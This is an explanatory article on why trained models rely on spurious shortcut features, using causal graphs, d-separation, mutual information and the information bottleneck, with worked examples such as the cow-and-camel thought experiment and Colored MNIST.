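# Causal models and the information bottleneck as explanations of spurious reliance in learned representations

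## What are spurious reliance, causal models and the information bottleneck?

Spurious reliance occurs when a trained prediction model bases its output on a feature that merely accompanied the correct answer in the training data. Such a model does well on similar data but fails when the feature no longer accompanies the answer. Two bodies of theory offer explanations. Structural causal models describe which statistical dependences survive a change of conditions. The information bottleneck, from information theory, describes what a compressed summary of an input keeps and drops.

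The usual illustration of spurious reliance is a classifier of cows and camels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a neural network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error but misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to use green landscapes to identify cows and beige ones to identify camels.

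The case is a thought experiment, though it is often presented as a finding. For instance, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) attributes such a network to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a study that did not include camels. Beery and colleagues did show something similar. A commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included water and beach, and in one case "mammal", but never "cow".

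The study's systematic evidence comes from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at the same sites and from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so background can hardly be the whole cause. Lighting and camera angle also change with the site. Training on more images from the same sites helped little. Accuracy on cropped images from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training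 images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Researchers still use these images to test whether models work in new places, as *WildIng* (2026) does for a model of wildlife photographs.

This section defines its terms with the thought experiment because it is simpler than the field data. The photograph is the input X, and the word "cow" or "camel" is the label Y. An environment E is one set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as one country's farms or one camera site, with its own joint distribution of features and label. The animal's shape is the causal feature C, whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, usually because it determines the label. The background is the shortcut S, which predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes across environments. A model shows spurious reliance when its output changes as the shortcut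 changes and the causal feature stays fixed. For example, if the model's answer changes from "cow" to "camel" when the same cow is pasted onto sand, the model relies on the background. A classifier that relies on the background can still score well as long as every cow it is tested on is on grass.

### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Ahuja and colleagues use a small one that fits the cows and camels. With 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and 1 for grass and 0 for sand, it comes to three equations:

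C := U

Y := C

S := C ⊕ W

The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right side produces the left and not the reverse. U is a fair coin toss that decides the animal, and the label copies the animal. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the background matches the animal when W is 0 and does not match it when W is 1. W is 1 with probability 1 − p, so p is the share of pictures in which the animal appears against its expected background.

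Environments differ in p. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that cows stand in pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. In the three-equation model, a rule that uses only the background is then right 80% and 90% of the time. Where p is 0.1, such as on a coast where cows usually stand on beaches, it is right 10% of the time. A rule that uses the shape is right everywhere, because the equation Y := C never changes. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns this example into a benchmark that uses vectors instead of single bits and lets the share of cows vary too. It multiplies the animal's coordinates by a hundredth and leaves the background's unchanged, so the feature a learner should use is numerically tiny.

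The causal graph of a model is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are C → Y and C → S, with no arrow between S and Y. The graph shows which variables directly affect which others but leaves out the functions and probabilities, so environments with different p have the same graph.

An intervention sets a variable and cuts it off from its usual causes. *Optimal Causal Representations and the Causal Information Bottleneck* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) gives the standard formal definition, in which do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the cow and camel model, do(S = 1) puts every animal on grass. Half of them are still cows, so the probability of the label "cow" under this intervention is 0.5. When the grass is observed rather than set by an intervention, the probability is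 0.9, given p = 0.9.

A trained classifier adds one more equation to the causal model, for its output Ŷ, which depends on the picture and so may depend on both C and S. Spurious reliance means that intervening on S changes Ŷ but not Y.

d-separation is a rule for working out from a causal graph, without any numbers, which variables must be independent given which others. To apply it, we check every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, and use three small patterns to determine whether dependence can travel along it.

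In a chain, one variable influences another through an intermediate. If a classifier uses only the background, the graph contains the chain C → S → Ŷ. The animal's shape is correlated with the output, but fixing the background blocks the path between them and removes the correlation. In a fork, such as Y ← C → S, the middle variable is a common cause. The label and background are correlated because both depend on the animal, and the correlation disappears when the animal is fixed.

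A collider, where two arrows meet in one variable, has the opposite effect, because knowing that variable opens a path that was closed. Suppose that animals and backgrounds in an archive start out independent, with half of each kind. An editor keeps every picture in which the animal and background match, and only one in nine of the rest. Whether a picture survives, K, depends on both features, so the graph is C → K ← S. The animal and background match in nine in ten of the surviving pictures, so the background predicts the animal, although neither influences the other. This is selection bias, which Arjovsky and colleagues give as the reason for their skewed photographs. The surviving pictures have exactly the distribution that the three equations produce with p = 0.9.

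The full rule combines these cases. Two variables are d-separated given a set of known variables if every path between them contains either a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither it nor anything downstream of it is in the set. The variables must then be independent given that set. But an open path does not guarantee dependence. If p is 1 in the training data, animal and background coincide in every picture, and the background alone gives the label. The shape then adds no information about the label once the background is known, even though the graph has an arrow from C to Y that S does not block. This independence results from the value of p, which the graph does not show.

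### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, correctly nine times in ten. The uncertainty before the call is the entropy of the coin, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which for two equally likely outcomes is 1 bit. After a call of "heads" the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, and the same formula gives 0.469 bits. The call has removed 0.531 bits. This reduction is the mutual information between coin and call, in general

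I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once one knows B. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent. I(A;B|D) is the same quantity for someone who knows D already.

The cow and camel model has the same arithmetic, with the label as the coin and the background as the friend. The background carries 0.531 bits about the label at p = 0.9 and 0.278 bits at p = 0.8, while the shape carries the full bit in both. But the number of bits can also stay the same when the environment changes. At p = 0.1 the background again carries 0.531 bits, because a friend who is nearly always wrong is as useful as one who is nearly always right, if you know which kind you have. A classifier that learns to use the background at p = 0.9 will still treat it as usually right when tested at p = 0.1, where it is usually wrong.

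Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used mutual information to define a good summary. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound wave, and a reader who wants only the words loses nothing. The existing theory of lossy compression could express this only after someone had specified which distortions of the signal matter, and for speech or protein sequences nobody knows how to specify that. Tishby and colleagues let a second variable decide: the relevant part of X is whatever it tells about Y. Write Z for the representation, meaning whatever a model computes from the input and passes on to its final prediction step. The information bottleneck is then the problem of choosing how Z depends on X, with randomness allowed, so as to minimise

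I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term counts the bits that Z retains about the input, the second counts the bits it retains about the label, and β sets the weight on label information. At β = 0 only compression matters, and the best Z maps every input to a single point. This empty summary is optimal for every β up to 1. Z gets its information about Y only through X, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z), and the objective cannot fall below zero, the value that the empty summary achieves. A large β favours detail. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) gives the exchange rate as 1/β bits of predictive information for each bit of compression. At β = 10 the method gives up a tenth of a bit about the label to save one bit of description, and this amount shrinks to zero as β grows without limit.

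This objective does not refer to causes. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. The method also uses a single joint distribution of X and Y, so it cannot compare environments. Simoes and colleagues give an example from mouse genetics. Laboratory and wild-derived strains of mice differ in both their mutations and their body mass, so a mutation common in the wild-derived strains will predict low body mass even if it has no effect on it. A bottleneck trained to summarise the genes with body mass as its target will keep that mutation.

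### Screening off

The phrase "screening off" comes from the philosophers of science Hans Reichenbach and his student Wesley Salmon. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but it gives no further information to someone who already knows the air pressure, so the pressure screens the barometer off from the storm. In the notation above, S screens C off from Y when I(Y;C|S) = 0. Philosophers mostly considered cases where a cause screens off a symptom, whereas the worry about shortcuts is that a symptom makes the cause redundant. Salmon proposed to explain events by sorting circumstances into classes within which the outcome has the same probability, and called the result a statistical relevance basis. He wanted an account of causation, but this construction uses only probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield observed that these classes are identical to the bottleneck's summary in the limit of large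 β.

### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that used it in a causal sense. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation does not generalise to unseen data, in 104 that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could raise more than one objection). All four objections could apply to one of their examples, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital.

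However, a correlation can be spurious in one of these senses and not in another. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon's phase affects both. This correlation is non-causal, but Bell and Wang point out that it is stable and useful for prediction. Most nurses are women, and this pattern is also stable, but many people would not want an image generator to reproduce it.

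In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, by contrast, a causal link produces an unstable correlation. A variable X₁ is random with variance σ², which differs between environments. Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Y causes X₂, but the best weights for predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ change with σ². They are 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂ when σ² is 10, and 1/21 and 20/21 when σ² is 20. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight, 1, in both environments.

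From here on, "spurious" means unstable across environments. This is close to the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Bell and Wang point out that authors rarely say which environments a correlation should hold across. The range has to be restricted because, as Ahuja and colleagues note, if every environment is allowed, then for any classifier there is an environment where every label is the opposite of the classifier's answer. A feature is therefore a shortcut only relative to a stated range of environments. Grass, for example, would be a sound way to recognise cows if they never left the pasture.

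### Compression as cause and as cure

Researchers who combine the two frameworks disagree about what compression does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, treat it as a source of spurious reliance. Their subject is language models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, where a correct answer earns the reward however the model arrived at it. If a shortcut predicts the reward about as well as proper reasoning does, they argue, training favours the shortcut because it offers "a more efficient compression" of the input. The causal feature is then surplus, and the representation loses it. (In their formula β multiplies the compression term, so a large β means strong compression, the reverse of the convention above.)

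Ahuja and colleagues propose compression as a remedy. They start from the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. When the causal feature contains all the information the input has about the label, as the animal's shape does, this requirement is too weak, because many classifiers that also put weight on the background satisfy it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a bottleneck constraint to remove the excess information, which in this example is the background. They prove that, for linear classification, the combined method generalises to new environments provided that the features there stay within the range of values seen in training.

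Both groups cite the same objective but expect it to discard opposite things. Simoes and colleagues instead argue that the ordinary bottleneck is the wrong tool for causal questions, and they replace I(Z;Y) with a measure of how much interventions on Z reduce uncertainty about Y. In the three equations for cows and camels, shape and background are each, taken alone, a fair coin toss, so recording either takes exactly one bit, and whenever p is below 1 the shape's bit carries more information about the label. If a network trained on such pictures still keeps the background and discards the shape, the reason must be something other than the number of bits.

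## Which causal structures make a feature a shortcut?

In the cow and camel model, the background predicts the label because the animal determines both. A background can also predict the label for other reasons, and in some of these cases it carries information that the animal's shape lacks. The table lists eight causal graphs. U is an unrecorded cause, and K marks whether a case is included in the data set. In each graph, d-separation guarantees exactly one independence among C, S and Y. Where K appears, this independence holds among the included cases.

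| How S and Y become correlated | Graph | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| C produces S | Y ← C → S | Y and S, given C |
| C and S share a cause | S ← U → C → Y | Y and S, given C |
| S produces C | S → C → Y | Y and S, given C |
| Selection on C and S | Y ← C → K ← S | Y and S, given C |
| Y produces S | C → Y → S | C and S, given Y |
| Selection on Y and S | C → Y → K ← S | C and S, given Y |
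| Y and S share a cause | C → Y ← U → S | C and S |
| S lies between C and Y | C → S → Y | Y and C, given S |

### Shortcuts that add nothing to the causal feature

In the top four graphs, every path from the background to the label runs through the animal, so fixing the animal blocks them all. For example, a region's climate may determine both which animals people keep and what the ground looks like. The ground then predicts the label "cow" only because it helps predict the animal, so it adds no information about the label once the animal is known.

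The arrow can also run from S to C. If good grass leads farmers to keep cows, the background is an indirect cause of the label, and planting grass in a desert would eventually change the labels of pictures taken there. The background still adds no information about the label once the animal is known. Selecting pictures by both C and S, as the editor of the picture archive does, also connects the two features, but the path from S to the label still runs only through the animal.

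### Shortcuts with information of their own

A shortcut can improve on a prediction made from the causal feature only if that feature doesn't fully determine the label. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, write the label as Y = m(C, η), where η is noise independent of the causal feature C. They distinguish spurious correlations between other features and C from those between the input and η. Only a correlation with η gives a model information about the label that C lacks.

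The best-known example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. This is the graph C → Y → S, where C is the digit, Y is the final label and S is the colour.

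Suppose that the digit points to label 1 and the colour to label 0. In the 90% environment the probability that the label is 1 is

0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25,

and in the 80% environment it is 0.43. In both cases the colour is the better bet. In the test environment the probability is 0.96, so the digit is. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.0% on the test environment, close to the 75% ceiling that the flipped labels impose.

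A hidden common cause of label and shortcut has a similar effect. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) made each digit's colour depend on whether its label had been flipped. Colour alone then barely predicts the label, because flips are about equally common in both classes. But colour is useful in combination with the digit, because it indicates whether the label was flipped. Checking each feature's correlation with the label separately would miss this shortcut.

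Selection on Y and S can produce the same data as an arrow from Y to S. Suppose that someone colours the digits at random, then keeps each image with probability 1 − ψ if its colour matches its label and ψ if it does not. For a kept image whose colour points to 0, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | C, S = 0, kept) = qψ / (qψ + (1 − q)(1 − ψ)),

where q is the probability of label 1 given the digit before selection. With q = 0.75 and ψ = 0.1 this is again 0.25. The whole joint distribution of digit, colour and label is in fact the same as in Colored MNIST, although here the label has no influence on the colour.

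When q = 1, however, the formula gives 1 for any ψ above zero. If the digit fixes the label, the colour adds no information about it, even though selection depended on the label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built such a data set, with selection on label and colour but no flipped labels. So selection on C and S never makes the shortcut informative about Y beyond what C provides, while selection on Y and S does so only when C leaves some uncertainty about Y. The same condition applies when the label produces the shortcut.

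### A feature between the cause and the label

The last graph in the table, C → S → Y, does not produce a shortcut. Let C be fire, S smoke and Y the sound of a smoke alarm. The alarm responds to smoke, so if we already know whether there is smoke, knowing whether there is a fire does not help predict the alarm. If the owner moves the alarm from a warehouse to a kitchen, smoke will more often come from toast, so the relation between smoke and fire will change, but the alarm will still respond to smoke in the same way.

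Smoke therefore has the stable relation to the label. It is the nearer cause, so it is the causal feature by the definitions used here. Relying on fire would be the mistake, since an alarm can sound without one. The graph is S → C → Y with the names exchanged. If the alarm also had a heat sensor, fire would affect it directly, and the causal feature would have to include both fire and smoke.

### Fully and partially informative causal features

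Ahuja and colleagues (2021) classify prediction problems by whether the rest of the input adds information about the label once an invariant feature is known. They call a feature invariant if it is informative about the label and the expected label given the feature is the same in every environment. An invariant feature is fully informative if, in every environment, the label is independent of the rest of the input given that feature, and partially informative if this independence fails in at least one environment. If the causal feature C is the invariant feature, I(Y;X|C) is zero in every environment when C is fully informative and positive in at least one when C is partially informative.

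Invariant features are often causal in the literature's examples, but not always. For instance, a doctor may predict a tumour from the shadow it casts on an X-ray image. The shadow is an effect of the tumour, but it is still invariant as long as the imaging and the share of patients with tumours stay the same, because the probability of a tumour given the shadow then doesn't change.

The two classes call for different explanations of spurious reliance. With unlimited data, the best predictor on the training distribution outputs P(Y|C,S). If we measure its errors by log loss, the penalty in bits for assigning a low probability to the true label, its advantage over the best predictor that uses only C is

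H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,S) = I(Y;S|C).

If C is fully informative about the label, S adds no information and the best predictor ignores it. If C is only partially informative and S carries some of the missing information in training, the best predictor uses S. When the two training environments of Colored MNIST are pooled in equal parts, the digit provides 0.19 bits of information about the label and the colour adds a further 0.30. A network that uses the colour is therefore right to do so for its training distribution, but its designers care about a different distribution.

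Experiments by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues fit this analysis. They trained networks in the ordinary way on up to 60,000 coloured digits and tested them on digits with the colour pattern reversed. The test errors were as follows.

| Training images | Selection, no flipped labels | Label produces colour, 25% flipped | Hidden common cause, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 78% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 24% | 75% | 68% |
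| 10,000 | 16% | 75% | 67% |
| 30,000 | 10% | 70% | 67% |
| 60,000 | 8% | 72% | 68% |

More data nearly removes the problem when the digit is fully informative. When it is only partially informative, sixty times as much data makes little difference, and the error stays far above the 25% that a model using only the digit would make. But the data sets differ in label noise as well as in their graphs, and the noise accounts for the difference in results. If a quarter of the labels had been flipped before selection, the data in the selection column would have had the same distribution as the data in the column beside it.

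When C is fully informative, reliance on S must have another explanation. It could be finite data, as the selection column suggests, or a tie, in which S predicts the label as well as C does on every training example. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example of a tie in which S causes C. Leaving noise aside, the label is 1 when C is positive and 0 when it is negative, and C is S plus or minus 1. S is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other, so the sign of S gives the label as reliably as the sign of C, however much data these environments provide. In the test environment, S is always 1 and C is S plus or minus 2, so half the labels are 0, and a predictor that uses the sign of S gets these wrong.

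A third explanation is the way networks learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) used a task that ruled out the usual explanations for failure. A straight boundary separates its two classes of digit perfectly, and the added "background" feature takes only two values and predicts the label imperfectly. They fitted the linear boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Its accuracy on data with the background reversed still fell further the more they strengthened the correlation between background and label in training. They trace such failures to the geometry of the training examples and to how slowly gradient descent corrects an early reliance on the background.

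### Predicting from causes and from effects

So far, the causal feature has produced the label, but in many prediction problems the label produces the feature. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, where the input causes the label, from anticausal prediction, where the label causes the input. It assumes that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

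In the causal direction, the model learns P(Y|X), which is the mechanism itself. For example, cells may splice genetic transcripts in much the same way across species even though their genomes differ, so a model of splicing trained on one species may transfer to another. In the anticausal direction, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) also depends on how common each label is. Suppose that a medical test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. If half of those tested are ill, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. If 1% are ill, it means about an 8% chance, even though the disease affects the test in the same way.

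Schölkopf and colleagues also predict when unlabelled inputs can help. These inputs improve an estimate of P(X), which by assumption contains no information about P(Y|X) in the causal direction but may help in the anticausal one, where clusters of inputs can correspond to labels. Their evidence was a meta-analysis of results from three other studies. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), a later review, reports similar results in language processing. These results support the asymmetry but do not directly support any claim about shortcuts. The argument also assumes that input and label have no hidden common cause. Schölkopf and colleagues note that even if P(Y|X) is stable, the model may not be, because learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit only where training inputs are common.

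The causal direction affects which class a problem belongs to. If the label Y produces the whole image, it may cause both the shape C and the background S, as in C ← Y → S. Fixing C does not block the arrow from Y to S, so the background adds information about the label unless the shape already identifies it without error. Anticausal problems are therefore partially informative by default, and a problem is fully informative when its labels are assigned from the input without noise.

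Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label, even for handwritten digits. Schölkopf and colleagues treat digits as anticausal, since a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented conversation in which a student disputes this. He argues that human annotators produced the labels in most image data sets by looking at the pixels, so predicting those labels is a causal problem. Another student replies that some labels don't come from the image, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray.

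Both readings can be right about the same picture because they concern different labels. If a writer means a 7 but draws something that looks like a 1, the intention is "7" and the annotation is probably "1". The shape may be enough to predict the annotation with certainty but not the intention. Whether the causal feature is fully informative therefore depends partly on what the label records.

### Counterfactual invariance

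Let S be a shortcut, a variable that should not affect the prediction, and let X(s) be the input that would have occurred had S been set to s, with all else fixed. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to S if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for every pair of values s and s′, so that changing the shortcut does not change the prediction.

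Ordinary data do not contain both versions of an input, so we cannot use them to check directly whether a predictor meets this definition. But a predictor that meets it can use only the part of the input that S does not influence, and the graph determines how that part is related to S. Veitch and colleagues work this out for two text problems. The first is predicting a film's star rating from its review, where the genre should not matter. The rating influences the text, so the problem is anticausal. The second is predicting how many readers mark a product review as helpful, where the review's positive or negative tone should not matter. Here the text influences the votes.

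Call the part of the text that S does not influence C. With film ratings, C is connected to the genre only through the rating, so a counterfactually invariant prediction must be independent of S given Y. With helpfulness votes, the answer depends on how tone and votes became correlated. If they share a hidden cause, such as the type of product, the graph is C → Y ← U → S. Y is a collider, and the prediction must be independent of S outright. Conditioning on Y would open the path and create a dependence even for a faultless predictor. If the correlation comes from selection on votes and tone instead, the graph is C → Y → K ← S, and the prediction must be independent of S given Y. (This case also requires that tone does not affect the votes through other parts of the text.)

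These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A predictor could pass the statistical test but fail the counterfactual one if changing the genre raised the predicted ratings of some reviews and lowered those of others without changing the overall distribution.

Choosing the wrong independence condition can leave a model more reliant on a shortcut. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on shopping reviews and penalised it for violating one of the two conditions. In one anticausal task, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial signal. Changing that signal changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the matching penalty and in at least 2.8% with the mismatched one. In another, the model predicted whether a product was in the category "Clothing", and the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

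Counterfactual invariance is also stricter than avoiding shortcuts. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. Tone then affects the label, helpfulness votes, through detail. Detail is the more direct cause and may be useful in every environment, but a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to tone must ignore detail.

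### The same data fit several graphs

The classification depends on the causal graph, which data seldom determine. Four of the graphs in the table imply that Y and S are independent given C, so independence tests could not distinguish them even with data on all three variables. Schölkopf and colleagues note more generally that the results of such tests are typically consistent with more than one causal model. Methods that narrow the choice further need extra assumptions, for instance about the form of the noise.

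Placing a problem in one of the two classes does not require choosing among those four graphs, because C is fully informative in all of them. If C and S were measured separately, testing whether Y depends on S given C would be enough to classify the problem for the environments at hand. But a photograph consists of pixels, so someone has to decide which function of the pixels counts as the causal feature before running the test.

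Data from one environment may not be enough to make that decision. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 85% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. These facts fit the graphs digit → label → colour and colour → label → digit equally well. The digit counts as the causal feature because Arjovsky and colleagues built the data that way and because the colour's reliability differs between environments. If the colour had matched the label equally often in both training environments, a learner would have had no statistical reason to prefer the digit.

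Researchers therefore usually assume which class a data set belongs to. Wang and colleagues object that methods based on a particular causal diagram rely on an assumption that is "untestable from the observed data". Ahuja and colleagues put most human-labelled data sets in the fully informative class, reasoning that people label the object and ignore its surroundings. They also put the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues in this class, explicitly assuming that the annotators did not need the background. They acknowledge, however, that the class is unknown for real data.

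The assumption is plausible for a cow in daylight, but Ahuja and colleagues mention an exception. When the object is blurred, annotators may use the background to identify it, in which case the label depends on the background even after accounting for the visible shape. A data set with some blurred pictures would be partially informative as a whole, although the shape determines the label in every clear picture. On the blurred pictures, a network that used the background would reproduce what the annotators did.

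## When does a shortcut screen off the causal feature?

If annotators label each picture by the animal's shape C, the causal graph contains the arrow C → Y, where Y is the label. No graph with this arrow implies that the background S screens off C from Y, that is, that I(Y;C|S) = 0. A path can only be blocked at a variable between its two ends, and the path C → Y has no such variable, so conditioning on other variables can never d-separate C from Y.

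Whether a shortcut screens off the causal feature depends on the probabilities in the training data. In the cow and camel model, for example, the background screens off the shape only when the two always match.

### Faithfulness

D-separation never guarantees a dependence, so researchers who infer a graph from data usually also assume faithfulness, meaning that the distribution has no independences beyond those that d-separation requires. If a distribution is faithful to a graph with the arrow C → Y, then C and Y stay dependent whatever other variables we condition on. So if a shortcut exactly screens off a direct cause, the distribution is not faithful to the graph.

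The textbook failure is a cancellation. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give a model with three independent noise terms of variance 1:

X₁ = N₁

X₂ = X₁ + N₂

X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

X₂ lowers X₃ directly. But X₁ tends to be high when X₂ is high, and X₁ raises X₃. The two effects cancel, so the covariance of X₂ and X₃ is exactly zero. If the noise is normally distributed, X₂ and X₃ are independent despite the arrow between them. If it is not, they remain dependent, and a researcher who checked only correlations would miss the dependence. Changing the 2 to 2.1 makes X₂ and X₃ correlated again.

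Such a coincidence looks unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) reports a theorem that, in linear models, the parameter values violating faithfulness have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never take those values. It treats faithfulness as a methodological rule that we should prefer a graph that implies an observed independence to one that merely permits it.

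In a second example from Kugler and colleagues, X₁ completely screens off X₂ from X₃, even though X₂ is a direct cause of X₃. X₃ depends on the sign of X₂ multiplied by a fair toss of +1 or −1. Reversing a fair toss leaves it fair, so once X₁ is given, X₃ has the same distribution whatever X₂ is. Even setting X₂ by hand would change only the outcomes of single trials, not their frequencies.

Shortcuts cause a different kind of failure. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the data contain no two pictures with the same background and different animals, which would reveal the effect of the animal (C) on the label (Y). That effect is still as strong as it could be, because an intervention that replaced a cow with a camel would change the label.

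The measure-zero argument does not rule out a perfect match, even though a perfect match is also a single point on a continuous scale. The argument assumes that nothing favours exceptional values, but several things do. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) lists deterministic relations among the causes of unfaithfulness, and predicts nearly deterministic ones wherever variables are almost indistinguishable, such as measurements at neighbouring points on a grid. People can also create a perfect match when they select training data. For example, the editor of a picture archive might discard every mismatch.

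If one picture in 1,000 breaks the pattern, a training set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no exception (0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61). The background then screens off the shape exactly in the training set, although not in the population.

### The conditions for exact screening

The definition of conditional mutual information gives

I(Y;C|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|C,S).

Screening is exact when the two terms on the right are equal.

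If C determines Y, the second term is zero and I(Y;C|S) = H(Y|S). This is zero only when S predicts Y without error in training. In the cow and camel model, the shape adds 0.469 bits of information about the label beyond what the background gives when the two match in 90% of pictures, 0.081 bits at 99% and 0.011 bits at 99.9%. The shape adds information only because a picture might be an exception, since the background alone would otherwise be enough to predict the label.

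Labels often contain mistakes. Suppose that C determines a noise-free label T, and that annotators record the wrong label with probability q, below one half, whatever the picture. Ahuja and colleagues use this noise model in their theory of linear classification. Write h(q) for the entropy of an event with probability q, that is, −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Given C, the uncertainty about Y is h(q), and S cannot reduce it. Now take one background, and let r be the probability that T = 1 given that background. The probability that Y = 1 is then

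r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q = q + r(1 − 2q).

This probability lies between q and 1 − q, so the uncertainty about Y is at least h(q), and it equals h(q) only if r is 0 or 1. Screening is therefore exact only when every background in the training data determines the noise-free label. In that case, S and C disagree with the recorded label on the same examples, which make up a share q of the data.

In both of these situations, S and C screen each other off, because the label also depends on S only through C. Screening can also run in only one direction. Suppose a hospital's file names include the recorded diagnosis, including any recording errors. The file name then screens off everything in the scan, but not vice versa, because the scan doesn't show the recording errors.

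Two features can screen each other off only if some combinations of them never occur. For every combination of a shape c and a background s that does occur, mutual screening requires

P(Y|c) = P(Y|c,s) = P(Y|s).

If every shape occurred with every background, these probabilities would all be equal, and neither feature would predict the label. So when two informative features screen each other off, the training data must be missing some combinations of the two, such as cows on sand. A researcher who has recorded both features can look for missing combinations in a cross-tabulation.

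### More than one minimal set of predictors

A Markov boundary of Y is a set of variables that screens off all the others from Y and has no smaller subset that does so. An ideal feature selection method would return such a set. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) notes that a faithful distribution always has exactly one Markov boundary, but that distributions with several are common in practice. When C and S screen each other off, {C} and {S} are both Markov boundaries, so a method that returns {S} has made no statistical error.

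The features need not be copies of each other. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) describes a disease and three genes. One gene causes the disease, another is only correlated with it, and neither gene's value determines the other's. These two genes provide the same information about the disease, so each forms a Markov boundary together with the third gene. An algorithm that stops at one boundary may return the correlated gene and miss the cause, even with an infinite sample.

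For example, suppose the pictures show two breeds of cow on two kinds of grass, in every combination, and camels only on sand. You can't infer the kind of grass from the breed, or the breed from the grass, but you can infer the label "cow" from either. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) credits the general idea to Lemeire and colleagues (2012), who called two variables information equivalent if knowing one is as good as knowing the other for predicting a third.

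Statnikov and Aliferis also looked for this redundancy in artificial data that closely mimicked real gene measurements. If small samples alone caused it, the number of equally predictive gene sets should have fallen towards one as the sample grew. The number fell at first, then levelled off. With between 4,500 and 30,000 samples, their algorithm still found 53 to 279 sets that were as predictive as the best and contained no smaller set it had found. This is evidence of lasting redundancy, although no test on a finite sample can show that two sets are exactly equivalent.

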